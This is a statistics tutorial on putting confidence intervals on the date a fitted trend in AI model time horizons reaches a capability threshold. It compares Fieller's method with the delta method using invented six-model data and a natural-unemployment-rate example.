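# Confidence intervals for the date a fitted trend reaches a capability threshold

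## What is being estimated when a trend line is read off at a threshold?

Forecasters of AI progress often plot some measure of capability against the release dates of AI models, fit a straight line through the points, and extend the line to the date at which it reaches a level of interest. That date is the trend's crossing date. A published crossing date should come with a margin of error, but the usual one, the estimate plus or minus two standard errors, can be badly wrong because the crossing date is calculated by dividing by the line's slope, which is itself an estimate.

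An ordinary regression predicts an unknown y from a known x. Here the forecaster knows y, the threshold, and wants the corresponding x, the date. Statisticians studied this problem long before AI and call it calibration, inverse regression, or inverse prediction. *investr*, Greenwell and Schubert Kabban's introduction to a software package for such problems, works through a similar example. Experimenters weighed 14 crystals after different growing times, and the goal was to find how long crystals must grow to reach an average weight of 8 grams. The estimate was 15.9 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 14.7 to 17.2. An AI forecaster does the same calculation for models, but there is one large difference. The experimenters had weighed crystals on both sides of 15.9 hours, whereas the forecaster has only models from before the crossing and must extend the line past the last of them.

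### Why the vertical axis counts doublings

The best-known trend of this kind comes from METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR reads it off a curve fitted to the model's successes and failures on a set of mostly software tasks. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling time of about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

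A quantity that keeps doubling is hard to read on an ordinary axis because the early values are squashed along the bottom. Plotting the logarithm fixes this. On a log2 scale, a horizon of one hour sits at 0, two hours at 1, four hours at 2 and 128 hours at 7, so each step up the axis is one doubling. Steady doubling becomes a straight line whose slope, b, is the number of doublings per month, and 1/b is the doubling time in months.

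METR's web page of current measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reports that for models released between early 2019 and March 2025, an exponential trend (a straight line on a log scale) fitted much better than a linear trend or a hyperbolic one, which shoots up without limit at a finite date. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) points out that release dates play no part in computing the horizons, so the exponential growth is an empirical finding. Nguyen and Fithian accept that finding but object to treating every doubling as the same amount of progress. When they recomputed the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 models, they found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although each is a tenfold increase.

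Counting doublings gives a rough forecast. If the trend line is at 27 hours today and doubles every 3.6 months, it is about 2.2 doublings below 128 hours (a little over three working weeks) and should reach that threshold in about eight months. Estimating the uncertainty in that forecast is harder.

### Six invented models and a fitted line

The arithmetic is easier to follow with a small set of invented numbers than with real data. The example has six models, released three months apart, each with a measured time horizon. The threshold, y0, is 7 on the log2 scale, which is 128 hours.

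| Release month x | Horizon in hours | y = log2 hours | Fitted line | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.38 | −1.40 | −1.00 | −0.40 |
| 3 | 1.24 | 0.31 | −0.25 | 0.56 |
| 6 | 1.77 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 9 | 1.91 | 0.93 | 1.25 | −0.32 |
| 12 | 2.71 | 1.44 | 2.00 | −0.56 |
| 15 | 8.88 | 3.15 | 2.75 | 0.40 |

On a chart, the points rise steeply from the first model to the second, slowly through the next three, and sharply again at the last. A straight line through the middle of them misses every point by a little. The best of the six models reaches nearly nine hours, about 7% of the 128-hour threshold, so the line must be extended far to the right to reach it.

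The idea behind the fit is that a true line exists, with a true intercept and a true slope, and that each model lands above or below it by some random error. Nobody sees the true line. Least squares estimates it by choosing the intercept a and slope b that make the sum of the squared vertical misses (the residuals in the last column) as small as possible. The solution has a closed form. Write x̄ for the mean release date, ȳ for the mean of the y values, and Sxx for the sum of (x − x̄)², which measures how widely the dates spread. Then

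b = [sum of (x − x̄)(y − ȳ)] / Sxx, and a = ȳ − b·x̄.

Here x̄ = 7.5, ȳ = 0.875 and Sxx = 157.5. The sum in the numerator is 39.375, so b = 0.25 and a = −1, and the fitted line is y = −1 + 0.25x. The slope is 0.25 doublings per month, so the doubling time is 4 months. The formula for a implies that the fitted line always passes through (x̄, ȳ), the centre of the data.

### How well six points fix a slope

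Another six models scattered randomly around the same true line would have given a different b. The standard error of b estimates how much b typically varies between such samples. The squared residuals sum to 1.152, and dividing by n − 2 = 4 gives s² = 0.288. Here n is the number of models, and 2 is subtracted because a and b were both estimated from the same data. The residual standard deviation s is 0.537, so a typical model sits about half a doubling off the line. Dividing s by the square root of Sxx gives a standard error of 0.0428 for b. Less scatter makes the standard error smaller, and so does a longer record, because dates that are further apart give a larger Sxx.

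The 95% confidence interval for the slope is b plus or minus q standard errors, where q is the Student-t quantile with n − 2 degrees of freedom. If the size of the errors were known exactly, the multiplier would be 1.96. But s is also an estimate, and a rather poor one from six points, so the multiplier has to be larger. For six models q is 2.776, for three it would be 12.7, and for hundreds it would be about 1.96. The interval here is 0.25 ± 0.119, or 0.131 to 0.369 doublings a month.

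People often misread the 95%, and the misreading does real damage in forecasting. If history were replayed many times with the same six release dates and the same true line but fresh random errors, each replay would give its own b, s and interval, and 95% of those intervals would contain the true slope. That share is the coverage of the procedure. The interval from 0.131 to 0.369 either contains the true slope or it doesn't. To say there is a 95% probability that it does, we also need a judgement, made beforehand, about which slopes are plausible. The interval also doesn't give a range in which 95% of future models will land.

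Correct coverage also doesn't guarantee that an interval is useful. A procedure that ignored the data and returned every number 95% of the time and no numbers the other 5% would have exactly 95% coverage. The stated coverage may also be wrong. A crossing date is a ratio of measured quantities, and Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, a guide for psychologists, found that most of the studies he cites that report such ratios had used a shortcut. Unless its rather special assumptions hold, that shortcut can give intervals with far too little coverage.

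### The crossing date as a distance divided by a speed

At the crossing date x0 the fitted line equals the threshold, so y0 = a + b·x0. Subtract a from both sides and divide by b:

x0 = (y0 − a) / b.

For the six models, the fitted line reaches 128 hours in month (7 + 1)/0.25 = 32, which is 17 months after the last model in the data.

The formula is correct but hard to reason about, because the errors in a, in the numerator, and b, in the denominator, are correlated. The fitted line pivots around the centre of the data, so a line that chance makes too steep also tends to start too low at month 0. In the six-model example, the correlation between a and b is −0.83.

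Measuring from the centre of the data gets rid of the tangle. Put ȳ − b·x̄ in place of a and simplify:

x0 = x̄ + (y0 − ȳ) / b.

Now the calculation starts at the mean release date, month 7.5. The top of the fraction is the distance from the average model to the threshold, 7 − 0.875 = 6.125 doublings. The bottom is the trend's slope, 0.25 doublings a month. Dividing gives 24.5 months, so the trend again reaches the threshold at month 7.5 + 24.5 = 32.

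In this form the numerator and denominator are uncorrelated, because the covariance of ȳ and b is proportional to the sum of (x − x̄), which is always zero. Raising all six points by the same amount changes ȳ but not b, and tilting them around x̄ changes b but not ȳ. If the errors are normally distributed, ȳ and b are also independent, so the forecaster can treat the remaining distance and the slope as separate sources of error and work out how much each contributes.

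The slope b contributes nearly all of the uncertainty in the crossing date. The standard error of ȳ is s/√6, or 0.219 doublings, which is under 4% of the 6.125 doublings between ȳ and the threshold. The standard error of b is 17% of b. An error of one standard error in ȳ moves the crossing date by 0.9 months. An error of one standard error in b moves it 3.6 months earlier if the true slope is steeper, or 5.1 months later if it is shallower.

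### Equal steps in slope are unequal steps in date

The confidence interval for the slope is symmetric, 0.119 on either side of 0.25 doublings per month, but the interval for the doubling time is not. Taking reciprocals of the slope's endpoints gives a doubling time between 2.7 and 7.6 months around an estimate of 4. It could be 1.3 months shorter or 3.6 months longer, so a single "plus or minus" figure can't describe it. The asymmetric interval is still valid. The true slope lies between 0.131 and 0.369 exactly when the true doubling time lies between 2.7 and 7.6 months, so the two intervals have the same coverage. Trimming the long side to make the interval symmetric would reduce that coverage.

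The crossing date inherits the same lopsidedness, multiplied by the distance. Hold the distance at 6.125 doublings and change the slope in even steps:

| Slope (doublings a month) | Doubling time (months) | Crossing month | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 2.9 | 25.0 | – |
| 0.30 | 3.3 | 27.9 | 2.9 later |
| 0.25 | 4.0 | 32.0 | 4.1 later |
| 0.20 | 5.0 | 38.1 | 6.1 later |
| 0.15 | 6.7 | 48.3 | 10.2 later |

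Each row lowers the slope by 0.05 and delays the date by more than the row before. Another equal step, to 0.10, would add over 20 months. As the slope approaches zero, the date moves later without limit. Franz attributes the odd behaviour of ratios to this same problem, a noisy denominator that comes too close to zero.

At the two ends of the slope interval, the crossing falls in month 24.1 and month 54.2. The line might reach the threshold 8 months sooner than estimated or 22 months later, a range that a single plus-or-minus figure cannot express. These two dates are not a confidence interval for the crossing date, because they treat ȳ as exact. A proper interval has to account jointly for error in the distance and in the slope.

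### What the arithmetic takes for granted

The calculation assumes that the true trend is straight on the log scale until it reaches the threshold. For AI trends, this is the most doubtful of the assumptions. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the original time-horizon paper, fitted a least-squares line to models from 2019 to early 2025 and found a doubling time of 207 days, or nearly seven months. It also noted that o3, the newest model tested, lay above the long-run trend. Kinniment and colleagues now report a doubling time of 3.6 months, about half as long. A confidence interval for the slope of a single straight line does not allow for the trend bending.

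The errors are also assumed to be independent from model to model. Kwa and colleagues say theirs are not, because all the models attempt the same tasks, and a batch that happens to be easy for AIs lengthens every horizon. If this had doubled all six horizons in the invented example, every point would be one unit too high and the estimated crossing date would be four months too early. The slope and scatter would be unchanged, so the residuals would not show the error. This is why Kwa and colleagues trust the slope of their trend more than the level of any single model.

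The errors should also have equal variance and, for the Student-t quantile to be exactly right, be normally distributed. METR warned in May 2026 that measurements of time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. If the longest horizons are the noisiest, the noise is mostly in the measurements of the newest models, which, like the oldest, have the most influence on the slope.

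The crossing date is when the trend line reaches a fixed threshold. A forecaster might instead want the date that corresponds to one particular new model's score. Greenwell and Schubert Kabban explain that the best estimate is the same in both cases, but the margin is wider for the new model because its score has its own error. With y0 fixed at 7, the errors in the estimated crossing date come only from ȳ and b.

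## How does Fieller's theorem give an interval for the crossing date?

The slope's confidence interval alone put the six-model crossing between months 24.1 and 54.2, but that treated ȳ as exact. Fieller's theorem accounts for error in both ȳ and b and still gives an interval with exactly 95% coverage. The method tests whether the true line could plausibly be at the threshold on each candidate date and keeps the dates that pass. This avoids working directly with the ratio (y0 − ȳ)/b.

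### Testing a single date

One candidate for the crossing date is month 40. If the true line crosses 128 hours in that month, its height there is 7. The fitted line's height there is −1 + 0.25 × 40 = 9, two doublings too high. Whether a gap of two doublings is surprising depends on how precisely six models determine the line's height that far beyond the data.

The fitted height at date x is ȳ + b(x − x̄). Because ȳ and b are uncorrelated, its variance is the sum of σ²/n from ȳ and σ²(x − x̄)²/Sxx from b, where σ is the true standard deviation of the errors. The second term grows with the square of the distance from the centre of the data, because an error in the slope moves the line more at dates further from the centre. Replacing the unknown σ with s and taking the square root gives the standard error of the height, which is 1.41 doublings at month 40. The line is 1.42 standard errors from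 the threshold there. This is below the cutoff q, which is 2.776 for six models, so the test does not reject month 40.

For any candidate date x, the test statistic is

T(x) = (y0 − ȳ − b(x − x̄)) / (s√(1/n + (x − x̄)²/Sxx)).

If x is the true crossing date, T(x) follows Student's t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom, whatever the true date, slope and scatter. The numerator averages zero because the true line's height at that date is y0, and σ cancels because it scales the numerator and denominator equally. T(x) is a pivot, which Dawid (2020), in *Fiducial inference then and now*, defines as a function of the data and the unknown parameter whose distribution is known and does not depend on the parameter's value.

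Testing every date x and keeping those for which T(x) lies between −q and q gives the Fieller set. The five rows below show the results for the six models.

| Candidate month | Fitted height | Threshold minus height | Standard error | T(x) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.00 | 3.00 | 0.58 | 5.19 | reject |
| 25 | 5.25 | 1.75 | 0.78 | 2.24 | keep |
| 32 | 7.00 | 0 | 1.07 | 0 | keep |
| 50 | 11.50 | −4.50 | 1.83 | −2.46 | keep |
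| 60 | 14.00 | −7.00 | 2.26 | −3.10 | reject |

The fitted trend is more than twice as far from the threshold at month 60 as at month 20, but its standard error is also four times as large at month 60, so the evidence against month 60 as the crossing date is weaker. The confidence set therefore extends much further after month 32 than before it.

Testing infinitely many dates at the 5% level requires no correction for multiple testing, because coverage depends only on the test of the true date. That test wrongly rejects the true date in 5% of repeated samples, so the set contains it in the other 95%.

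Any regression program can run the test for a single candidate date. If you subtract that date from every release date and refit, the new intercept is the line's height at that date, and the program prints its standard error.

### Solving for the two ends

Nobody has to test dates one by one, since the condition can be solved with school algebra. Write u for x − x̄, the months from the mean release date, and D for y0 − ȳ, the distance of 6.125 doublings. A date is in the set when

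(D − bu)² ≤ q²s²(1/n + u²/Sxx).

Both sides contain u², so this is a quadratic inequality. The coefficient q²s²/Sxx on the right is the square of q times the standard error of b. Dividing it by b² gives g, so q²s²/Sxx = g·b². Collecting terms,

b²(1 − g)u² − 2bDu + (D² − q²s²/n) ≤ 0.

When g is below 1, the curve on the left opens upwards, and the inequality holds between its two roots. For the six models q × (standard error of b) is 0.119, so g = (0.119/0.25)² = 0.226, and the inequality becomes

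0.0484u² − 3.0625u + 37.15 ≤ 0.

Its roots are u = 16.4 and u = 46.9. Adding the mean date of 7.5 gives the 95% Fieller interval for the crossing date, month 23.9 to month 54.4. The estimate is month 32, so the interval extends about 8 months before it and 22 months after it.

The same solution in closed form, with x0 for the estimated crossing date, is

x0 + [ g(x0 − x̄) ± (qs/b)√((x0 − x̄)²/Sxx + (1 − g)/n) ] / (1 − g).

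Greenwell and Schubert Kabban call this the inversion interval, because it comes from inverting a test. The term g(x0 − x̄)/(1 − g) moves the centre of the interval later, here by 7.1 months, and the term after the ± sign gives a half-width of 15.3 months. The interval is 39.1 ± 15.3. The best estimate is still month 32, and the midpoint, month 39.1, is not a forecast. Setting g to zero in the formula gives the interval that forecasters more often publish, which is symmetric around month 32.

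The value of q matters a good deal with only six models. Using 1.96, which assumes σ is known exactly, would put the late end of the interval at month 44.5 instead of 54.4. The difference of about ten months arises because s is only a rough estimate of σ.

### What g measures, and where the late end comes from

The square root of g is the margin of error on the slope as a fraction of the slope, which is 0.119/0.25, or 47%, for the six models. The value of g also determines whether the interval has a late end. As the candidate date x increases, T(x) approaches −b divided by the standard error of b, which is −5.85 here. The test can reject very late dates only because 5.85 is larger than q. As g approaches 1, the size of this limit approaches q and the late end of the interval moves later without bound. Once g reaches 1, the interval has no late end.

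The value of g depends only on the slope, the scatter, the release dates, the number of models and the confidence level, not on the threshold. A forecaster can therefore calculate g once for a trend and know how lopsided the interval will be for any distant threshold.

A shortcut makes the late end easy to understand. For dates far beyond the data, the 1/n under the square root is tiny beside (x − x̄)²/Sxx. At month 54.4 it is 0.17 against 14.0. Dropping it leaves

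late end ≈ x̄ + D / (b − q × standard error of b).

The late end comes from dividing the remaining distance by the slowest slope that the data allow. For the six models this gives 7.5 + 6.125/0.1313 = 54.2, and the exact answer is 54.4. The early end uses the fastest slope, 0.369, which gives 24.1, and the exact answer is 23.9. The approximate dates are the same two that the slope interval gave on its own, and allowing for the error in ȳ moves each end outwards by only about a quarter of a month. That error would matter more if the threshold were close to the data.

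By the same shortcut, the interval runs from roughly 1/(1 + √g) to 1/(1 − √g) times the estimated time to the crossing, which is 24.5 months here, with all times measured from the mean release date.

| g | Early end: multiply by | Late end: multiply by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.91 | 1.11 |
| 0.10 | 0.76 | 1.46 |
| 0.226 (six models, 95%) | 0.68 | 1.90 |
| 0.50 | 0.59 | 3.4 |
| 0.620 (six models, 99%) | 0.56 | 4.7 |
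| 0.90 | 0.51 | 19.5 |

With g at 0.01, the interval is nearly symmetric and any method works. As g rises towards 1, the early multiplier falls towards one half and the late multiplier grows without limit, so the interval can start no earlier than about half the estimated wait but can end arbitrarily late.

The 99% interval for the same data shows this. The Student-t cutoff with four degrees of freedom rises from 2.776 to 4.604, so g rises to 0.620, and the interval runs from month 20.8 to month 123. The early end is 3 months earlier than in the 95% interval, and the late end is nearly 69 months later. The 99% interval for the slope goes down to 0.053 doublings a month, a doubling time of almost 19 months, and at that rate 6.125 doublings take more than nine years. The midpoint of the interval for the crossing date is month 72, which is 40 months after the estimate.

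### Reading the interval off a chart

Most plotting software can draw a confidence band around a fitted line. At each date, the band covers the heights within q standard errors of the line. For the six models, it is narrowest at the mean date, month 7.5, where it extends 0.61 doublings above and below the line. Its edges curve away from the line on either side of that date, so it extends 1.08 doublings at month 15, when the last model was released, and 2.97 at month 32.

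A horizontal line at the threshold of 7 enters the band at month 23.9, where the upper edge rises through 7, and leaves it at month 54.4, where the lower edge does. These dates are the Fieller limits, because a date passes the t-test exactly when the band at that date includes the threshold. The band therefore gives a range of dates for a given height when read horizontally, as well as a range of heights for a given date when read vertically.

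The picture also shows why the interval is lopsided. Far to the right, the upper edge climbs at nearly 0.369 doublings a month, while the lower edge flattens towards 0.131. The lower edge therefore meets the threshold at a shallower angle, so a small change in its height moves the meeting point a long way.

In the crystal-growing experiment that Greenwell and Schubert Kabban analyse, the horizontal line at 8 grams crosses the band in the middle of the data, where its edges are almost parallel. The interval is therefore nearly symmetric, with limits 1.23 hours below the estimate and 1.27 hours above it. In the AI example, the same formula gives limits 8 months before the estimate and 22 months after it.

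### Reading it off an ellipse

A different drawing, from *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (von Luxburg and Franz, 2007), puts the slope on the horizontal axis and the remaining distance on the vertical axis. The six models together become a single point, (0.25, 6.125). The line from the origin through that point has a steepness of 6.125/0.25 = 24.5, which is the estimated number of months from the mean release date to the crossing. Every other line from the origin represents a different number of months, with steeper lines meaning later crossings.

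An ellipse around the point shows its uncertainty. Its axes are horizontal and vertical because ȳ and b are uncorrelated. It extends q standard errors in each direction, which is 0.119 doublings a month to the left and right and 0.61 doublings up and down. The two lines from the origin that just touch the ellipse have steepnesses of 16.4 and 46.9, and adding 7.5 gives months 23.9 and 54.4 again. In *Inverting the indirect*, Hirschberg and Lye treat this as an optimisation problem, in which the Fieller limits are the smallest and largest ratios on the ellipse.

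The steeper line touches the ellipse near its left-hand tip, at a slope of 0.132 and a distance of 6.19. The worst case therefore combines almost the lowest slope on the ellipse with almost the original distance, which is roughly the combination the slow-slope shortcut uses. At 99% confidence the ellipse is wider, so its tip is close to the vertical axis and the touching line is nearly vertical. If the ellipse reached the axis, the interval would have no finite late end.

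If each quantity is measured in its own standard errors, the ellipse becomes a circle. The line through its centre then leans 11.8 degrees from the vertical, and the two lines that touch the circle lie 5.6 degrees on either side of that line. The interval is therefore symmetric as an angle. It becomes lopsided when the angles are converted back to months, because each extra degree towards the vertical adds more steepness than the one before.

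Von Luxburg and Franz use projection to explain why the two touching lines give 95% coverage. The true slope and true distance are the coordinates of a point on the diagram, and the line from the origin through that point represents the true number of months. Projecting the diagram along this line reduces the line to a dot and the ellipse to an interval. That interval is an ordinary 95% t-interval for the dot's position, so it contains the dot in 95% of samples. Whenever it does, the true line passes through the ellipse and therefore lies between the two touching lines.

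With four degrees of freedom, the ellipse therefore contains the true slope and distance together only about 88% of the time, not 95%. In another 7% of samples, the ellipse misses the true point but the wedge between the touching lines still contains the true line. This is easy to get wrong. Von Luxburg and Franz report that an error in Milliken's 1982 geometric proof led him to conclude that Fieller's regions were too wide. Guiard published a corrected proof in 1989.

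### When the theorem is exact

Franz lists three conditions under which T follows Student's distribution exactly. The two estimates must be jointly normal, their variances and covariance must be known up to a common scale factor, and the estimate of that factor must be independent of the two estimates and follow a scaled chi-square distribution. In many applications the second condition fails because nobody knows in advance how noisy the numerator is relative to the denominator.

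A straight-line trend meets all three conditions if the errors are independent and normal with equal variance. The second holds because the variance of ȳ is σ²/n and that of b is σ²/Sxx, so the release dates determine both except for the unknown σ. The theorem is then exact, however shallow the trend. Sample size affects the interval's width but not its 95% coverage.

The interval is only approximate when those assumptions fail. Somewhat non-normal errors do little damage with dozens of models, because averages such as ȳ and b tend towards normality anyway, but this helps little with only six. If some measurements are noisier than others, a weighted fit restores exactness only if the forecaster knows the relative noise levels.

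Errors shared by all the models, such as an easy batch of tasks that lengthens every horizon, are a bigger problem because they don't show up in the residuals. The interval doesn't widen to account for them, so it contains the true crossing date less than 95% of the time.

For a curved trend the interval is also approximate. Greenwell and Schubert Kabban note that the coverage is exact for a straight line, but that for nonlinear curves the method relies on large samples and on treating the curve as locally straight. If a trend bends upwards on the log scale, a forecaster can still cut its confidence band with a horizontal line, but the resulting limits are less reliable.

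Von Luxburg and Franz show that Fieller's method needs only a valid confidence interval for each weighted sum of the numerator and denominator, and normal errors are one way to get that. Fox (1991), in *Interval Estimation in Calibration Models*, extends Fieller's argument to fits with several explanatory variables by writing the regression in matrix form. A forecaster could use that version for a trend that depends on, say, training compute as well as release date.

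### Fieller, Creasy and the argument of 1954

In *The distribution of the index in a normal bivariate population*, Fieller (1932) derived exact and approximate formulas for the distribution of a ratio of two normal variables ("index" was the older word for ratio). That distribution is awkward to turn into an interval because it depends on the unknown true means. The t-test avoids this difficulty because the numerator of T is a weighted sum of normal variables, with no division.

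The practical need for the theorem came from biological assay, where a drug's potency relative to a standard preparation is a ratio of two noisy estimates. Fieller worked on the problem in a 1940 paper on standardising insulin and a 1944 paper on assay statistics. Later writers disagree about when the theorem first appeared. Franz cites the 1940 paper for the classic solution, while Hirschberg and Lye date the interval technique to 1954, when Fieller set it out in a symposium on interval estimation in the *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society*.

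At the same symposium, Monica Creasy presented different limits for the same ratio. Both she and Fieller used fiducial inference, R. A. Fisher's attempt to make probability statements about an unknown quantity without assuming any prior beliefs. Buehler (1979), in *Fiducial Inference*, gives the simplest case. One measurement x comes from a normal distribution with unknown mean μ and standard deviation 1. The difference x − μ is a pivot, because it has a standard normal distribution whatever the value of μ. Fisher kept that distribution after seeing x, and so treated μ as normally distributed around x. In this case the 95% fiducial limits, x ± 1.96, are the same as the confidence limits.

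The theories diverge for a ratio of two unknown means. Fieller applied the argument to a single combined pivot, T. Creasy gave each mean its own fiducial distribution and derived the distribution of the ratio from the pair, an approach similar to Fisher's treatment of the difference between two means with unequal variances (the Behrens–Fisher problem). Buehler calls the resulting conflict the Creasy–Fieller paradox and attributes it to the different pivots.

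Dawid shows that two such routes must agree only when some statistic depends solely on the quantity of interest and pure error. Such a statistic exists for a mean divided by a standard deviation, and the routes give the same answer. None exists for the ratio of two means, so Creasy's answer need not match Fieller's.

The six-model example illustrates the disagreement. As x moves from the distant past to the distant future, T(x) starts near +5.85, climbs to about 28.6 around month 6, falls through zero at month 32 and levels off near −5.85. Student's distribution with four degrees of freedom puts about 0.2% of its probability below −5.85, and no date corresponds to those values. Fieller's pivot therefore gives exact intervals without giving a complete probability distribution for the date.

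Creasy's method gives a complete distribution, so it must assign dates to the 0.2% of cases where the true slope is negative. A falling line that is now below the threshold must have crossed it in the past, so the method counts these cases as crossings before the data were collected. This is odd for a forecaster, because a trend that is really falling will never reach the threshold and fits more naturally in the far future.

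If the scatter s is treated in the same fiducial manner, Creasy's recipe gives the six models a 95% interval from month 23.7 to month 53.2, close to Fieller's 23.9 to 54.4. At 99% it gives month 19.8 to month 92, against Fieller's 20.8 to 123. The late end is 31 months earlier because of how Creasy's recipe counts downward trends, which moves 0.2% of the probability from one end of the calendar to the other. That is a large part of the 0.5% that each tail holds at the 99% level.

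The choice between Fieller's method and Creasy's depends partly on what the interval is for. Creasy's distribution gives the probability that the crossing comes before, say, month 40, which Fieller's method cannot strictly do. However, Creasy's 95% intervals need not contain the true date in 95% of repeated samples. The same is true of the Behrens–Fisher limits, and Buehler describes the Behrens–Fisher problem as an early example of fiducial limits that are not confidence limits.

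Fisher joined the printed discussion of Creasy's paper, and the dispute continued after his death. Wilkinson (1977), in *On Resolving the Controversy in Statistical Inference*, rejected both solutions. He objected to Creasy's because a joint distribution for two means does not, in general, justify a distribution for their ratio. He objected to Fieller's because it ignores how far the observed point lies from the origin when each mean is measured in standard errors. The data determine the ratio more precisely when that distance is larger, and Wilkinson thought the stated confidence should reflect this. His own solution gave wider limits than either.

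Forecasters who attach a "95% confidence interval" to a date are claiming that their method produces intervals containing the true date 95% of the time. *A Characterization of the Fieller Solution* (Koschat, 1987) shows that, within a large class of sensible procedures for the ratio of two normal means, only Fieller's has exactly the coverage it states.

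## Why does the delta-method interval mislead?

Statistical software usually calculates the margin of error for a ratio with the delta method, which approximates the ratio with a linear function of its numerator and denominator. For the six models, this gives a 95% interval from month 20.1 to month 43.9. Fieller's interval, from the same data, runs from month 23.9 to month 54.4, so the delta interval starts nearly four months too early and ends more than ten months too early.

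### A straight line in place of the ratio

Write the crossing date as x̄ + D/b, where D is the distance y0 − ȳ. Suppose chance changes D by a small amount d and b by a small amount e. A first-order Taylor expansion keeps the terms proportional to d and e and ignores their squares and products, so D/b changes by approximately

d/b − (D/b²)e.

The first term is the time it takes to cover the extra distance, and the second is the time a steeper slope saves. In the six-model example, 1/b is 4 and D/b² is 98, so an extra 0.1 doublings of distance delays the crossing by 0.4 months, and a slope steeper by 0.01 doublings a month brings it forward by 0.98 months.

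Because ȳ and b are uncorrelated, the variance of the whole expression is the variance of ȳ times 1/b² plus the variance of b times D²/b⁴. Those variances are s²/n and s²/Sxx, and D/b equals x0 − x̄, so the sum simplifies to

(s²/b²)(1/n + (x0 − x̄)²/Sxx).

For the six models, the delta-method variance is 4.608 × 3.978 = 18.3, so the standard error is 4.28 months. With the Student-t multiplier of 2.776, the interval is 32 ± 11.9 months. Many forecasters would use 1.96 instead and report month 23.6 to month 40.4, which leaves out the last 14 months of Fieller's interval.

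The delta-method interval is Fieller's formula with g set to 0, which leaves only x0 ± q standard errors. But g is 0.226 here, and the delta method drops it from only part of the formula. For a distant threshold, the interval's half-width is still about √g times the time from the mean release date to the crossing.

Both intervals come from a t-test of each candidate date. Fieller's method recalculates the standard error for each date, while the delta method keeps it fixed at its month-32 value of 1.07 doublings. On a chart, this replaces the widening confidence band with two lines parallel to the trend, 2.97 doublings above and below it.

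The fitted line is therefore 2.97 doublings from the threshold at both ends of the delta interval, but the evidence against the earlier date is much stronger. At month 20.1 the line's standard error is only 0.58, so T is 5.1, the p-value is about 0.007, and the test clearly rejects that date. At month 43.9 the standard error is 1.57, so T is −1.9 and the p-value is about 0.13. The test doesn't reject that date or any later date up to month 54.4.

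### What the straight line gets wrong

Equal changes in slope do not change the date by equal amounts, but the delta method assumes they do. The table compares the delta method's dates with the true dates for the six models, holding ȳ fixed.

| Slope (doublings a month) | True crossing month | Straight-line approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 25.0 | 22.2 |
| 0.30 | 27.9 | 27.1 |
| 0.25 | 32.0 | 32.0 |
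| 0.20 | 38.1 | 36.9 |
| 0.15 | 48.3 | 41.8 |
| 0.10 | 68.8 | 46.7 |
| 0 | never | 56.5 |

The approximation is the tangent to the curve at the estimated slope. The curve lies above this tangent everywhere else, so the approximate date is too early for any other slope, and both ends of the delta interval are too early. The error is largest in the last row, where the approximation gives month 56.5 as the date a trend with no growth reaches 128 hours, although such a trend would never reach it.

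A second problem is that the crossing date's variance across replays of history is infinite, so the standard error of 4.28 months can't be an estimate of how much the date would vary. A normally distributed slope b has some probability of landing arbitrarily close to zero, where 1/b is enormous. The normal density is roughly constant near zero, so the average of 1/b² involves the integral of 1/b² over that region, which is infinite. The average of 1/b doesn't exist either. Franz notes that a ratio has only "pseudo" values for its mean and variance, which come from cutting off the part of the distribution where the denominator is near zero.

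For the six models this is mostly a technicality. If the true slope were 0.25 and its standard error 0.0428, a fitted slope below zero would occur only a few times in a billion repetitions of the experiment. In practice the interval misleads because of the curvature, which matters at slopes easily consistent with the data.

### The answer depends on the scale

A forecaster could just as soundly apply the delta method to the logarithm of the date and convert the endpoints back into months, but the interval would be different. It would also depend on the date from which months are counted, because the same date is 32 months after the first model and 17 months after the last, and the two counts have different logarithms.

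| Quantity given a symmetric interval | 95% interval for the crossing |
|---|---|
| Date | month 20.1 to 43.9 |
| Log of months since the first model | month 22.1 to 46.4 |
| Log of months since the mean release date | month 22.6 to 47.3 |
| Log of months since the last model | month 23.4 to 49.2 |
| Reciprocal of months since the mean release date | month 24.0 to 55.1 |
| Fieller's interval | month 23.9 to 54.4 |

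The late end of the interval moves by 11 months between the first and fifth rows, although the data and confidence level are the same. The reciprocal does best because it puts the slope in the numerator, which removes most of the curvature. Fieller's interval avoids this problem because it tests each date, and expressing a date on a different scale doesn't change whether the test rejects it.

The same problem affects doubling times. For an estimated doubling time of 4 months, the delta method gives a standard error of 0.68 months and an interval of 2.1 to 5.9 months. Converting the endpoints of the slope's confidence interval to doubling times gives 2.7 to 7.6 months.

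### Two intervals for the same unemployment rate

Economists face this problem when they estimate the natural rate of unemployment, the rate at which inflation holds steady. In a regression of the change in inflation on unemployment, the natural rate is where the fitted line crosses zero, so estimating it is like estimating the date a trend reaches a threshold. Staiger, Stock and Watson (1997), in *How Precise Are Estimates of the Natural Rate of Unemployment?*, estimated it at 6.2% from monthly American data for 1955 to 1994. The delta method gave a 95% interval from 5.16% to 7.24%. Inverting a test, as Fieller did, gave 4.74% to 8.31%, which is about 70% wider.

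The slope was 2.6 standard errors from zero, so g was about 0.59. Staiger and colleagues found that the 95% delta interval was close to the 90% Fieller interval, which ran from 5.14% to 7.57%. They thought this was most likely because the delta interval covered the true rate less than 95% of the time.

Both ends of that delta interval are too close to the estimate, whereas in the AI example both are too early. The difference comes from how far the crossing lies from the mean of the data. Near the mean, Fieller's interval is nearly symmetric and wider than the delta interval by a factor of about 1/√(1 − g). Far from the mean, it also shifts away from the data.

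An example in lecture slides from the University of Oslo shows the second pattern. The estimated natural rate is 5.73%, with a delta interval from 4.43% to 7.03%. With the same estimates, Fieller's quadratic gives about 4.8% to 8.0%, so both delta limits are too low. In this example, g is 0.21, almost the same as for the six models.

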